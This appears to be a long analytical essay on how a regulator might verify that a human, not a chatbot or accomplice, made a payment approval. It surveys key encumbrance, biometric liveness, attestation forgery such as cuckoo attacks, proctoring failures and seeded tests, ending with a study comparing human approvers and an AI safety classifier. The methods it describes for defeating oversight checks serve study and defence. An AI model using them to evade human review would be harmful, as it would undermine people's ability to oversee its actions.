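*Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2023) describes how trusted execution environments could help people sell votes. Alice creates her voting key inside one, running a program that signs ballots only for Bob. Mallory, who is bribing her, can check the program and be sure that Alice can't use the key to vote for anyone else. Alice can accept the bribe because Mallory never learns the key, which might also control her money.

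In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) built a working system of this kind for cryptocurrency keys. It creates a key that no person sees and attaches a policy Γ to it. When a user P requests a signature on a message m, the program calculates Γ(P, m, st), where st is the current state, including the key's earlier uses. It signs only if the result is 1. Dana's policy could return 1 only when her assistant requests a signature for this €40,000 payment and the program has not yet signed.

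Their prototype runs on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that executes programs in trusted hardware, and setting up one of their more elaborate policies cost about five cents. They also tested the idea on a real credential, a non-transferable employee token that the blockchain company Flashbots issued to an encumbered key. The team showed how somebody could have sold access to the token, then released the key to an employee instead. Borrowers can also lend their access to others without the original program detecting it, so Dana's assistant could pass his single use to the purchasing agent.

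Encumbrance would also remove the fear that terrorist-fraud resistance relies on. In Swiss-Knife, the assistant can recover Dana's key because he holds both rows of answers. Suppose a trusted execution environment beside the terminal holds the rows instead, answers each challenge, and deletes the rows after one session. The assistant then sees only one answer per round, as any eavesdropper would, and keeps nothing useful. The same approach should work against TREAD, where the program in the trusted execution environment could refuse to answer a second time.

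This is an inference from the two papers, which apply encumbrance to votes, messages and blockchain assets but don't prove this result. The program would also have to be fast enough. An ordinary processor may be too slow for exchanges that allow only nanoseconds, though it might meet the much looser limits that some payment systems use.

Even so, a proof of resistance might remain formally valid. Such proofs often rely on a simulator or extractor with access to everything the accomplice holds. If this includes the protected memory, the extractor can still find the key, although the real accomplice can't. Kelkar and colleagues identify this problem in ordinary proofs of knowledge, where the extractor has access to the entire prover, including parts that different people may control.

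### Proofs of complete knowledge

Kelkar and colleagues propose a stronger test, called a proof of complete knowledge. It shows that somebody could have read the whole key while producing the proof, and could therefore use the key without restriction. An encumbered key can't pass, because the program holding the key must never reveal it. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) explains that a wallet can't guarantee its restrictions once its key has leaked, so a proof remains valid for as long as the key exists.

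One version uses a trusted execution environment to guard against encumbrance. The owner enters the key into a special program, and the hardware certifies that the program received it. This works only if nobody can run one such environment inside another. Otherwise, an outer program could pass the key to an inner program without anyone seeing the key.

The other version uses a chip built for mining Bitcoin, which computes hashes about two million times faster than an ordinary processor but accepts only unencrypted input. The owner has to solve a series of hashing puzzles against the clock. Each attempted solution must contain an answer of the form

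s = r + c·w,

where w is the secret key, r is a random number fixed at the start of the round, and c is a challenge. The puzzle is hard enough that the owner will almost certainly have to try several challenges with the same r, and two answers are enough to reveal the key. Suppose w = 5 and r = 7. The challenges 2 and 4 give the answers 17 and 27, so anyone watching the chip's input can compute (27 − 17)/(4 − 2) = 5. (Real systems use remainders after division by a very large number.) The verifier receives only one answer per round and doesn't learn the key.

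An encumbering program can't avoid the chip because it would be too slow to do the hashing itself. With eight rounds of five seconds, the team calculates that a modern mining chip would fail less than once in a million attempts, while a network of 10,000 ordinary processors would succeed less than once in a million. They built a version with an old mining machine that cost about $100.

The regulator could demand such a proof when Dana registers her key, but this would not restore the deterrent against terrorist fraud. Dana could pass the test, then put a copy of the key into a program that lets her assistant use it only once. The proof shows that somebody, in this case Dana, has unrestricted access to the key, but not that every copy is unrestricted.

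The proof works better against vote-buying than in Dana's case because Mallory, the vote buyer, needs exclusive control of Alice's key. If Alice can read her key and the voting system lets her vote again, she can take the bribe and then change her vote. Dana's assistant needs only one approval, regardless of what else Dana can do with her key.

Kelkar and colleagues note that the proof shows only that some party could read the key. If Dana runs the test on somebody else's machine, that person may learn the key while she doesn't. A briber might also pay only if the owner chooses not to look at the key, so the method works best when nobody can detect whether she looked. Flaws in trusted hardware could let a cheat forge the certificate. They could also undermine encumbrance, and Austgen and colleagues leave such attacks out of their security model.

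The regulator can't both stop Dana from copying her key and obtain a proof of complete knowledge for it. To prevent copying, it would want a card that never reveals the key to anyone, but the proof requires a key that somebody can read. The regulator would have to decide which kind of lending worries it more.

| Limit | Assumption dropped | Guarantee regained |
|---|---|---|
| Full hand-over | Dana can copy the secret | The answers come from one particular device, which someone else may be holding |
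| Indistinguishability | Colluders can match honest messages and their timing | A test can work, but α + β is still at least 1 − δ |
| Classical position check | Colluders can store and forward everything they receive | Something at the claimed position answered |
| Quantum position check | Colluders can share unlimited entanglement | Something at the claimed position answered, for schemes with a proof against the entanglement available |
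| Position check with a secret | Colluders can read or modify the device | The device with the secret is at the claimed position |
| Encumbrance | The key may exist only inside a restricted program | Somebody can use the key freely, so no borrower can be sure of exclusive control |

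## Can timing or biometrics show that a human made the decision?

Suppose Dana's staff card never reveals its key, and the regulator runs the approval terminal over a secure radio connection. Three links must still hold for the terminal's record to be any evidence of her decision on the €40,000 payment. The key must be in the device that answered (key to device), the device must be with Dana (device to body), and the answer must express a judgement that Dana made (body to judgement).

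Distance bounding covers only the first link, since a card in a drawer passes the test as easily as one in Dana's hand. One could try to extend the method by including Dana in the timed exchange, so that one measurement covers both the card and the person.

### Timing a person instead of a card

A terminal could show Dana a coloured letter and time how long she takes to press the matching button. If she were at home and someone relayed the letters to her, the signals would take longer to travel. By the distance formula for cards, each millisecond of uncertainty in the round trip makes her distance uncertain by 150 kilometres. (The survey by Avoine and colleagues gives 30,000 kilometres for a variation of 0.1 milliseconds, but this is an arithmetic error and the correct figure is 15 kilometres.) If Dana's reaction times varied by 50 milliseconds, her distance would be uncertain by 7,500 kilometres.

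People's reaction times vary about that much even in the simplest task. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared. The average response took 231 milliseconds, and the standard deviation of one person's responses was typically 40 milliseconds, enough time for light to travel 6,000 kilometres and back. In a second group, in California, it was 53 milliseconds, enough for almost 8,000 kilometres and back.

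But a distance-bounding answer has to depend on the challenge, so a task that requires a choice is a better comparison. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production in a visual choice*, had 1,466 people press one button for a blue P and another for an orange P or an F of either colour. They took 550 milliseconds on average, with a trial-to-trial standard deviation of 162 milliseconds. That standard deviation corresponds to about 24,000 kilometres, more than the distance between any two places on Earth.

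A relay to Dana's home 30 kilometres away would add 0.2 milliseconds at the speed of light. Ordinary network equipment might add several more, which is still small next to 162. Detecting a shift of 0.2 milliseconds by averaging responses would require an average accurate to about 0.1. That would take (162/0.1)², or 2.6 million, button presses, which is 400 hours at Dana's normal pace. The terminal would also need an equally precise measure of her usual speed, but average times in the second study rose by 2.8 milliseconds per year of age, so a month of ageing would slow her by about as much as the relay.

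Besides, anyone can tell a blue P from an orange one, so Dana's assistant could press the buttons. A program could too, and would only have to wait half a second before answering. An answer that arrives 5 milliseconds after the challenge can't have come from a person, but a slower one may have come from a person or a program.

### What a liveness check tests

Biometric checks link the device to Dana's body more directly. The sensor compares a fingerprint or face with a stored reference, and a liveness check tests whether the sample comes from a living person rather than a photograph, a mask or a silicone finger. Slides by CITeR (2025), a biometrics research centre, quote a slogan from 2001: "It is 'liveness', not secrecy, that counts." Dana's face is not secret, so the check has to establish that the face itself, not a copy, is in front of the camera.

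FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024) covers the false reject rate (how often a biometric system rejects the right person), the false accept rate (how often it accepts a stranger) and the impostor attack presentation accept rate (how often it accepts an impostor using a fake biometric).

The limit for false matches is much stricter than the one for impostors with fakes. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, the revision of the US login guidelines tightened the limit for false matches from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A later draft recommended keeping the success rate of impostors with fakes below 15%. Meier, of the face-recognition company FaceTec, objected to that figure in a comment on the draft and asked for zero. An approval like Dana's resembles a login, and Meier also pointed out that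 the draft required liveness detection when a person first proves their identity but not at each later login.

These figures are upper limits, and a good product may do much better, but showing that it does takes a lot of testing. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) includes a table for the "rule of 3", a statistical shortcut for tests that find no errors. If N independent trials produce no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/N. Supporting a claimed false match rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 comparisons with no false matches.

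All these rates of wrongful acceptance measure how often the wrong person gets in. The international test standard (ISO/IEC, 2017) describes fakes for two kinds of attacker: impostors, who want to pass as someone else, and concealers, who don't want the system to recognise them. Dana is neither when she uses her own finger to approve a payment she hasn't read. The system correctly finds that the finger is live and hers, so it would accept her even if its false accept rate were zero.

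The check is still worth having, because Dana can't just leave her phone and PIN with a colleague if the system requires her face, provided that someone independent enrolled it. But she can help an accomplice in ways that a victim of identity theft wouldn't. She could sit in front of a camera at home, turning her head when the system asks, while the accomplice feeds the live video into the approval system.

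Most liveness tests don't cover injection attacks. The current edition of the test standard (ISO/IEC, 2023) considers only attacks at the capture device, such as holding a mask up to the camera. NHIMG's *NIST 800-63-4 raises the bar on digital identity assurance* distinguishes these from injection, in which someone tampers with the camera, the data stream or the device so that the verifier receives forged media. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the current US guidelines have added requirements for detecting injection. An ISO/IEC ballot text proposes an international standard on the subject.

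These changes mainly respond to deepfakes, synthetic videos that can now imitate a person during a live check. Some products detect deepfakes under test conditions. The vendor iProov (2025) announced that its system had passed an accredited laboratory's tests at the "high" level of CEN/TS 18099, a European specification for injection attacks. A pass covers only the forgeries the laboratory tried, so a regulator cannot use it to determine how often newer ones would get through.

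Dana's video from home is real, so deepfake detection software wouldn't flag it. The verifier would have to establish that the video came from a particular camera in the finance office, and that camera probably belongs to her employer.

### Repeating a machine's verdict

Now suppose Dana really is in the office, and a camera that nobody has tampered with records her face. She pastes the invoice into a chatbot, reads "approve", and presses the button. Her answer is a single bit, and it looks the same whether she or the chatbot chose it.

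The regulator could ask her to explain her decision in person. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, tested how people react to an "echoborg", their term for a person who speaks a machine's words. A researcher in another room read a chatbot's replies aloud to a woman wearing a hidden earpiece, and she repeated them. In the second and third experiments, the researcher also typed whatever the participant said into the chatbot.

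In the first experiment, 41 people each conversed for ten minutes with a chatbot and a human, and then said which was which. All 21 who read the replies on a screen chose correctly, and so did 18 of the 20 who heard two women speak them. The human voice raised the chatbot's average rating for how human it seemed from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 10, but it didn't reliably fool people who knew that one source was a machine.

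In their second experiment, Corti and Gillespie told 58 people that they would meet either someone speaking a chatbot's words or someone pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from a chatbot. Eleven of the 30 people who read the words as text thought a person was pretending to be a chatbot, compared with 22 of the 28 who heard a woman speak them face to face.

The third experiment is closest to an ordinary interview, because the 41 participants expected a conversation with another volunteer and had heard nothing about chatbots:

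| | Replies on a screen | Replies spoken by a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 20 |
| Felt they had spoken to a computer or robot | 14 | 3 |
| Suspected a person was acting or using a script | 2 | 15 |

The woman's presence mostly hid the machine, but the conversation still didn't seem genuine. Replies took about four to six seconds on average, and the chatbots of the time often failed to follow the conversation. Corti and Gillespie also think the laboratory setting made people more suspicious.

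Better words might have removed much of that suspicion. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram secretly supplied the words for 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers noticed. Unlike the chatbots of 2015, current language models can hold a conversation as Milgram did, and questions about one invoice are easier than ten minutes of small talk. A five-second pause while Dana "checks the file" would hardly seem odd. The experiments were small and did not involve invoices, but they give the regulator little reason to trust an interview as proof that the reasoning was Dana's.

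It is also hard to define what the proof should show. Dana may reasonably ask a chatbot to summarise a long contract, check the important points and then decide. The decision is hers if she would have rejected the payment on finding something wrong, but not if she would have pressed whatever button the chatbot named. These two cases can leave identical records whenever the payment is sound, because they differ only in what Dana would have done with a bad one.

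### Reading time

The time between opening a document and approving it can sometimes show that nobody read it, but it can't show who pressed the button. Judging whether the time was too short requires an estimate of reading speed. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated an average of 238 words per minute for English non-fiction, with most adults between 175 and 300. Brysbaert also cites a review which found that speeds above 1,000 words per minute are impossible without severe loss of understanding.

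Suppose the €40,000 payment depends on a 3,000-word contract. An average reader needs nearly 13 minutes to read it, and even at the limit of 1,000 words per minute it takes three. If the record shows that Dana approved the payment two seconds after first receiving the contract, she cannot have read it. In that time she could read about eight words at the average speed and 33 at the limit.

Dana might only need to find a few clauses. Brysbaert describes an older theory in which readers scan for particular words at 650 words per minute. At that rate, she would still need more than four minutes to scan the whole contract.

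The refutation is much weaker for a short approval card. An average reader needs four seconds to read a 15-word card, and someone who sees the same layout every day might take in the amount and the supplier in two. The refutation also fails if Dana read the contract the day before, so the verifier has to know when she first had access to it, not just when she opened the approval page.

A verifier that sets a minimum review time should base it on the fastest plausible reader. If it required 13 minutes for the contract, it would reject roughly half of the honest readers, including some who took 11 minutes and understood every word. A minimum of three minutes would reject almost nobody who had read it properly. But Dana can meet either minimum by opening the contract and doing something else until the time has passed. Timing can therefore expose a review that was too short, but it can't distinguish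 reading from waiting or asking a chatbot.

### The 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

Timing evidence can be strong when nobody has tried to disguise it, as a case from American health insurance shows. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to former Cigna employees, software picked out claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. One former doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

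Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. Some claims may have been reviewed carefully, but even if a proper review took only one minute, 100 hours would be enough for just 6,000 claims, or 2% of them.

The patients received letters with a doctor's name on them. One patient, himself a physician, had claimed $350 for a vitamin D test. Cigna rejected the claim as medically unnecessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection. An independent reviewer then read his file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

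Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a longer statement, Cigna said the software only matches codes and uses no AI. It said PxDx covers about 50 tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. Cigna also said that the check happens after treatment and that doctors can resubmit a rejected claim with a corrected code.

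The dispute is therefore partly about what "review" means. An average reader reads fewer than five words in 1.2 seconds. A doctor might confirm in that time that two codes don't match, but couldn't read a patient's file. Cigna sent ProPublica four objections after publication. None of them, as ProPublica listed them, disputes the 1.2-second figure.

Patients sued Cigna. The policies at issue said that a "medical director" would decide whether treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that it had discretion to interpret this as permitting the algorithm. In a preliminary ruling in 2025, summarised in Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*, a federal court in California called that interpretation an abuse of discretion. It let some of the claims proceed and dismissed others with permission to amend them. The court has not yet decided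 whether Cigna broke the law. Georgetown Law's *Kisting-Leung et al. v. Cigna Corporation et al* lists an order of dismissal on 13 August 2026, but the case continued. In the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 24 August, both sides proposed 29 October as the date for the patients' brief on whether they can sue as a class.

The relayed judgement can also come from another human. In an account on the website of PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, a former Cigna medical director recalls colleagues who pasted in a rejection written by a nurse and moved on, which staff called "click and close". Cigna replied that its medical directors may not "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation and that it expects thorough, independent reviews. The doctor's name on such a rejection would be genuine, and the reasoning would look medical because a nurse had written it.

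The PxDx times became known because Cigna kept monthly scorecards of how many cases each doctor handled. Volume alone can show that a reviewer had too little time, even without a time for each click. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Forty eight-hour working days would leave at most 9.5 seconds per claim. A reviewer can't get around this limit by leaving pages open, because the claimed reading times would add up to more hours than there are in a working day. Dana approves only a few large payments a week, so this check can't show whether she read the contracts.

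## Can trusted hardware or a supervised room close the gap?

Because Dana approves so few large payments, her company and the regulator could take some trouble over each one. They might give her a device that even she can't open, or have her do the review in a place where nobody can help her.

### A card that Dana can't open

To help her assistant from a distance, Dana has to extract information from her device, such as the key or Hancke and Kuhn's two rows of answers. *Formal Analysis of Distance Bounding with Secure Hardware* (Kılınç and Vaudenay, 2018) studies the case where the device never releases such information. Its model splits the prover into two parts. The hardware, such as the chip in a smart card, holds the key, runs only its assigned program and exchanges messages only with its holder. Dana controls everything else on her side, including any app that passes messages between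 the chip and the terminal.

An attack succeeds in this model if the terminal accepts Dana while her hardware is far away. A protocol is secure if this almost never happens, whatever Dana and her accomplices do. Earlier definitions had to assume that she wouldn't hand over her key, but here she never has it.

Kılınç and Vaudenay prove that a protocol meets this standard exactly when the hardware, on its own, resists mafia fraud. This holds because Dana's software contains no secret, so a thief could run it too. A dishonest Dana with a trusted chip can do only what a thief standing next to an honest person's card can do, which is send the chip messages and read its replies. Neither can look inside the chip, so a protocol that stops the thief also stops Dana.

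Hiding the key is necessary but not enough. Suppose a secure chip in Dana's phone computes the two rows and passes them to an ordinary app, which answers the terminal. The key never leaves the chip, but Dana can still copy the rows from the app and send them to her assistant. The chip therefore has to give the timed answers itself. Dana's software can do other work, such as encrypting messages for privacy, as long as security doesn't depend on that software.

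Since the hardware only has to stop thieves, the protocol can be very simple. As in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the card and the terminal both compute 2n secret bits for each session. But here half the bits are the challenges the terminal will send, and the other half are the correct answers. In each round, the card returns the matching answer if it receives the expected challenge, and stops if it doesn't.

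A relay that guesses challenges in advance will therefore soon cause the card to stop responding. Its chance of passing n rounds is at most about 3/2ⁿ⁺¹, which falls below one in a million after 21 rounds. SKI needed 531 rounds to reach that level against collusion, although that figure allowed for radio noise and this protocol doesn't.

This simple design relies heavily on the chip. If Dana extracted the key, she would know every challenge in advance and could time her answers from home so that they seemed to come from nearby. Honest cardholders would still be protected against relays. Kılınç and Vaudenay concede that someone might break the hardware, but they consider it more reasonable to rely on a chip that is expensive to open than on a dishonest person's reluctance to share a key.

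But Dana can still lend the whole card to her assistant. The hardware is then right beside the terminal, so this isn't an attack under the model. Lending may even be safer for her than before, because although he could misuse the card while he has it, he learns nothing he can use after she takes it back. A fingerprint reader on the card would make lending harder, to the extent that its liveness checks work.

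### Which machine is answering?

Trusted hardware could also protect the approval screen by signing an attestation that identifies the program that displays it. But it is hard to know which machine the attestation describes.

*Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) examines this problem for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. The TPM records which software the computer has loaded and signs that record. The manufacturer's certificate proves that the signature comes from a genuine TPM, but it doesn't prove that this TPM is the one in the computer on the user's desk.

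This makes a "cuckoo attack" possible. Malicious software on the user's computer forwards the attestation request to another machine that the attacker owns. That machine has a genuine TPM and is running the approved software, so it returns a valid attestation. The user concludes that her own computer is safe and types her secrets into it.

Parno traces the error to the assumption that a computer truthfully reports which TPM it contains. Measuring the delay wouldn't have helped, because the TPMs of the time took at least half a second to sign, long enough for light to circle the Earth almost four times. A better remedy is a trustworthy way to reach or identify the right chip, such as a special port wired directly to it or a barcode on the computer's case.

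Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Presence attestation*, look for a remedy that requires no new hardware. The user, Alice, has a phone she wants to check and a second computer that she already trusts. The trusted computer first confirms that it is communicating with genuine protected software somewhere, and shares a fresh secret key with it. Alice then helps to establish whether this software is running on her phone, in one of three ways:

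- Sight: the trusted computer displays a random picture, and the protected software has to capture it promptly with the phone's camera.
- Scene: Alice photographs an object of her choice. The protected software sends the picture to the trusted computer, where she checks that it shows the same object.
- Location: the protected software reports its GPS position, and Alice checks it on a map.

The scene and location versions protect only against attacks carried out entirely in software. The sight version can also detect an attacker who relays the picture to another phone by showing it on a second screen, because redrawing the picture takes about 17 milliseconds on a screen that refreshes 60 times a second. An attacker could use a faster screen, so an extended version sends pictures back and forth. With a typical phone screen and a fast camera, each round adds at least 8 milliseconds to the attacker's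 time, however good the attacker's equipment is.

All of this is meant to protect Alice from being deceived. If Dana is deceiving the regulator, the scene and location versions are useless, because she makes the final comparison and can falsely report a match. The regulator could instead run the sight version from its own computer, which does the comparison. It would then know that protected software had a view of its screen. But it would have only Dana's word that the software was on the device she used to review the payment, since she could point a different phone at the screen.

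Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a well-placed extra camera, connected to a machine elsewhere, can defeat the sight version. A stranger would have trouble positioning one, but Dana could put it on her own desk. Parno's analysis starts from a trusted person who vouches that the computer is physically secure, so the regulator would have to send somebody other than Dana.

### How much does it cost to break the hardware?

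An attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it, and attacks on trusted execution environments in server processors have become much cheaper. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, the devices used in two attacks from that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, cost between $50 and $1,000.

Those attacks applied to servers with an older type of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) extended this kind of attack to the current type for less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted from a fully patched Intel machine the key that certifies attestations, which let them forge attestations for programs running with no protection. They also presented an attestation from another computer's Nvidia processor as their own, much like a cuckoo attack.

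All three attacks require physical access to the server. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company's technology is not meant to prevent such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no mitigation. This position is defensible when the customer rents a server in a guarded data centre. But in Dana's case, the company under suspicion may own the server, and one attack costing less than $1,000 could supply false attestations for many €40,000 payments.

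Physical access isn't always necessary. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors derive their attestation keys. An attacker with full control of the server's software could then forge reports that the server ran any version of the protective firmware, including a fully updated one. The finding covers only that generation. None of these attacks targets the simpler chips in smart cards, so they don't show that Dana could open her card.

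Even if no one breaks the hardware, the regulator still has to take a lot on trust. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, says users have to trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and key management, among other things. It adds that an attestation proves which code was loaded, but not that the code is correct.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic and instead proposes proving who manages the machine. A trusted organisation signs a certificate for the unique number of each processor in its care, and the verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation. An attestation from any other machine fails this check, which takes only about 5 milliseconds.

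The scheme assumes that the organisation is honest and keeps attackers away from its machines. A certificate from Dana's employer would therefore prove only that the server is in the suspect's possession. A certificate from the bank would be far more useful, but the security of the attestation would still depend on ordinary locks and guards, and someone inside the building could get past those. KU Leuven, the university behind part of the work on Battering RAM, gives the example of a data centre's maintenance staff, who could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

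### Cutting off outside help

If the regulator needs a guarded building anyway, it could put Dana in it too. Shielding, which blocks signals between a person or device and the outside world, would then stop a relay without the verifier having to measure any delays. An exam hall similarly separates candidates from anyone who might give them the answers.

Shielding has a basic limit, which Parno demonstrates for computers. Cutting off the network is not enough to defeat the cuckoo attack. It stops the malicious software from reaching the attacker's TPM, but the attacker can extract the key from that TPM beforehand and give it to the software, which then produces perfect answers offline.

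People can prepare in the same way. Dana might bring a phone with a language model that runs offline, or she might remember her manager's instruction to approve the invoice. A search could find the phone but not the instruction. The regulator could make specific advice harder to give by not showing her the invoice until she is in the room. This works best if the company is honest, because otherwise her manager can tell her beforehand to approve everything from one supplier, and she needs no further details.

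### What exam supervision catches

Shielding a room costs money. Would a webcam in Dana's office be enough instead? Many universities faced the same question when they had to supervise exams remotely during the pandemic.

*On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) tested a widely used system at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Proctorio records students through their cameras and microphones, monitors their computers, and flags suspicious behaviour. Thirty computer science students took a mock exam. The team told six to cheat in whatever way they chose, and asked five others to act nervous without cheating.

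| | Cheating students (6) | Honest students (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 0 | 0 |
| Suspected by human reviewers | 1 | 1 |

The team then adjusted the software's settings specifically to expose the students they knew had cheated, but three of the six still didn't stand out under any settings. The human reviewers couldn't see what students were doing below chest level, and the videos in which students showed their rooms were often too blurry or missed the desk. The reviewers found watching whole recordings so boring that they switched to the moments the software had highlighted.

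Six cheats is a small sample. A system that catches 39% of cheats would still miss all six in about one in twenty such experiments. The students were also unusually skilled with computers and could share ideas. But a colluding finance officer might have expert help too, and an earlier informal test at Twente found that Proctorio could hardly detect even simple cheat sheets.

Motherboard reported that a Proctorio spokesperson responded by citing three other studies with larger samples. None was a controlled experiment, so they couldn't show directly how many known cheats the software catches.

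Supervision can still change behaviour if people believe it works. Alessio, Malay and colleagues compared online test results for 147 students in several sections of one course, nearly half of whom took the tests unsupervised. The students supervised online scored 17 points lower on average. This suggests that supervision discouraged cheating, although stress or technical problems could explain some of the gap. Most of the Twente students also expected supervision to deter cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compare the effect to a placebo. But supervision is unlikely to deter Dana for long if her accomplice knows how little the system detects.

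There is also evidence in favour of remote supervision. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19: Has cheating increased?* examined data from a Dutch economics programme and found no increase in suspicious grade patterns when exams moved online under supervision. Grades also remained closely related to students' other characteristics. This is reassuring about ordinary students during the pandemic, but today's chatbots give much better answers than anything those students could have consulted.

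The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body based in Britain that has more than 500,000 students worldwide according to The Accountant, has since largely given up on remote exams. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* announced that, because of concerns about security as technology evolves, its scheduled exams would move to centres from March 2026, except in countries without one. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) reports that ACCA called the spread of AI tools a "tipping point" and that it still allows exceptions for medical needs.

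ACCA gave up remote exams, even though they were convenient for its students, because it no longer trusted the supervision. Its decision doesn't show how much cheating took place. A webcam in Dana's office would probably be an even weaker check, since her employer controls the office and might be helping her.

### A review room for Dana

A supervised review room would combine the card, the guarded hardware and the exam hall. Suppose an organisation chosen by the regulator runs one near Dana's office. A visit might go like this:

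1. An attendant compares Dana's face with a photograph that an independent body took when she registered.
2. She leaves her phone, watch and papers in a locker, and the attendant checks that she has no other devices.
3. She enters a room that blocks radio signals. Its terminal has a wired connection to the bank and nothing else.
4. The terminal displays the €40,000 payment exactly as the bank would execute it, together with the invoice and the contract.
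5. She approves or rejects the payment with her card. The terminal and the attendant each sign a record of the visit, which goes directly to the regulator.

The room would provide some evidence for each of the five claims, but much more for some than for others:

| Claim | What the room adds | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The key was used | The terminal checks a signature from her card | Somebody registered the wrong card in her name |
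| The named person was present | The attendant identifies her | The attendant is fooled or bribed |
| The true action was shown | The bank's own data appear on a guarded screen | Somebody has tampered with the terminal or the data |
| The person examined it | She has the documents and few distractions | She doesn't read them |
| The verdict was the person's own | Nobody can advise her during the review | She follows instructions she received earlier |

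The cost per decision would depend mainly on how many people shared the room. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the room costs €30,000 a year, the attendant €40 an hour and Dana's time €60 an hour. A half-hour visit would then cost €50 for the two people's time. With 2,000 visits a year, the room would add €15 per visit, for a total of €65, or about 0.16% of Dana's payment. If only Dana used it, three times a week, the room would add about €200 per visit, for a total of about €250, or 0.6%.

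Either amount might be acceptable for a payment of €40,000, but not for one of €200. Time is a tighter limit than money. At half an hour per visit, one room can handle only 16 visits in an eight-hour day, while an agent may produce hundreds of requests. Dana could review several payments in one visit, but the agent would have to wait for her next appointment. Urgent payments would need another procedure, and a dishonest company might label ordinary payments urgent to avoid the room.

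The room would also intrude on Dana's privacy. She would have to accept a search, a stored photograph and a log of her movements, and her family couldn't reach her during the review. Some people can't hand over every device, such as those who depend on a hearing aid or an insulin pump that uses radio. The operator would have to make exceptions for them, as ACCA does, and stop others from abusing those exceptions.

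In other respects, a room is less intrusive than remote supervision, because it doesn't need access to Dana's home or her own computer. *Anti-cheating software was not secure*, an article in the Dutch university news magazine Cursor, describes a flaw in Proctorio that could have let criminals record students through their webcams and get into their email and payment accounts. Proctorio fixed the flaw a week after receiving the report. In June 2021, a Dutch appeal court allowed the University of Amsterdam to use such software, partly because large numbers of students couldn't enter its buildings. That argument would be weaker for one finance officer who can walk to a room nearby.

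The regulator would still have to trust the attendant, the room's operator, the terminal's manufacturer, the bank and whoever registered Dana's card and photograph. It could reduce the risk of collusion by rotating attendants, requiring two from different employers, or sending inspectors without warning. Collusion would then require more people, but it would still be possible. If Dana's company ran the room and paid the attendant, the record would be little better than the company's existing log.

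Even an honest attendant couldn't tell whether Dana was reading the contract or just looking at it.

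## Can hidden test cases reveal a rubber stamp?

The regulator can use a seeded test to learn whether Dana reads her invoices. A seeded test is a faulty action planted among real ones to see whether the overseer rejects it. One invoice in Dana's queue might ask for €40,000 where the contract says €14,000, or name an account that doesn't belong to the supplier. If she approves it, the bank stops the payment and the regulator learns that she missed the fault.

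How much we can infer about Dana from a missed fault depends on how often an honest reviewer would have caught it. In a large recent experiment, software testers caught faults about one time in seven.

### What 1,053 testers missed

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, it asks the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which an outside research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

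Of the 1,053 testers, 143 rejected the command, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (here an AI model that decides which actions to block) replaces the user's approval. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The full comparison follows from the published totals:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
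|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

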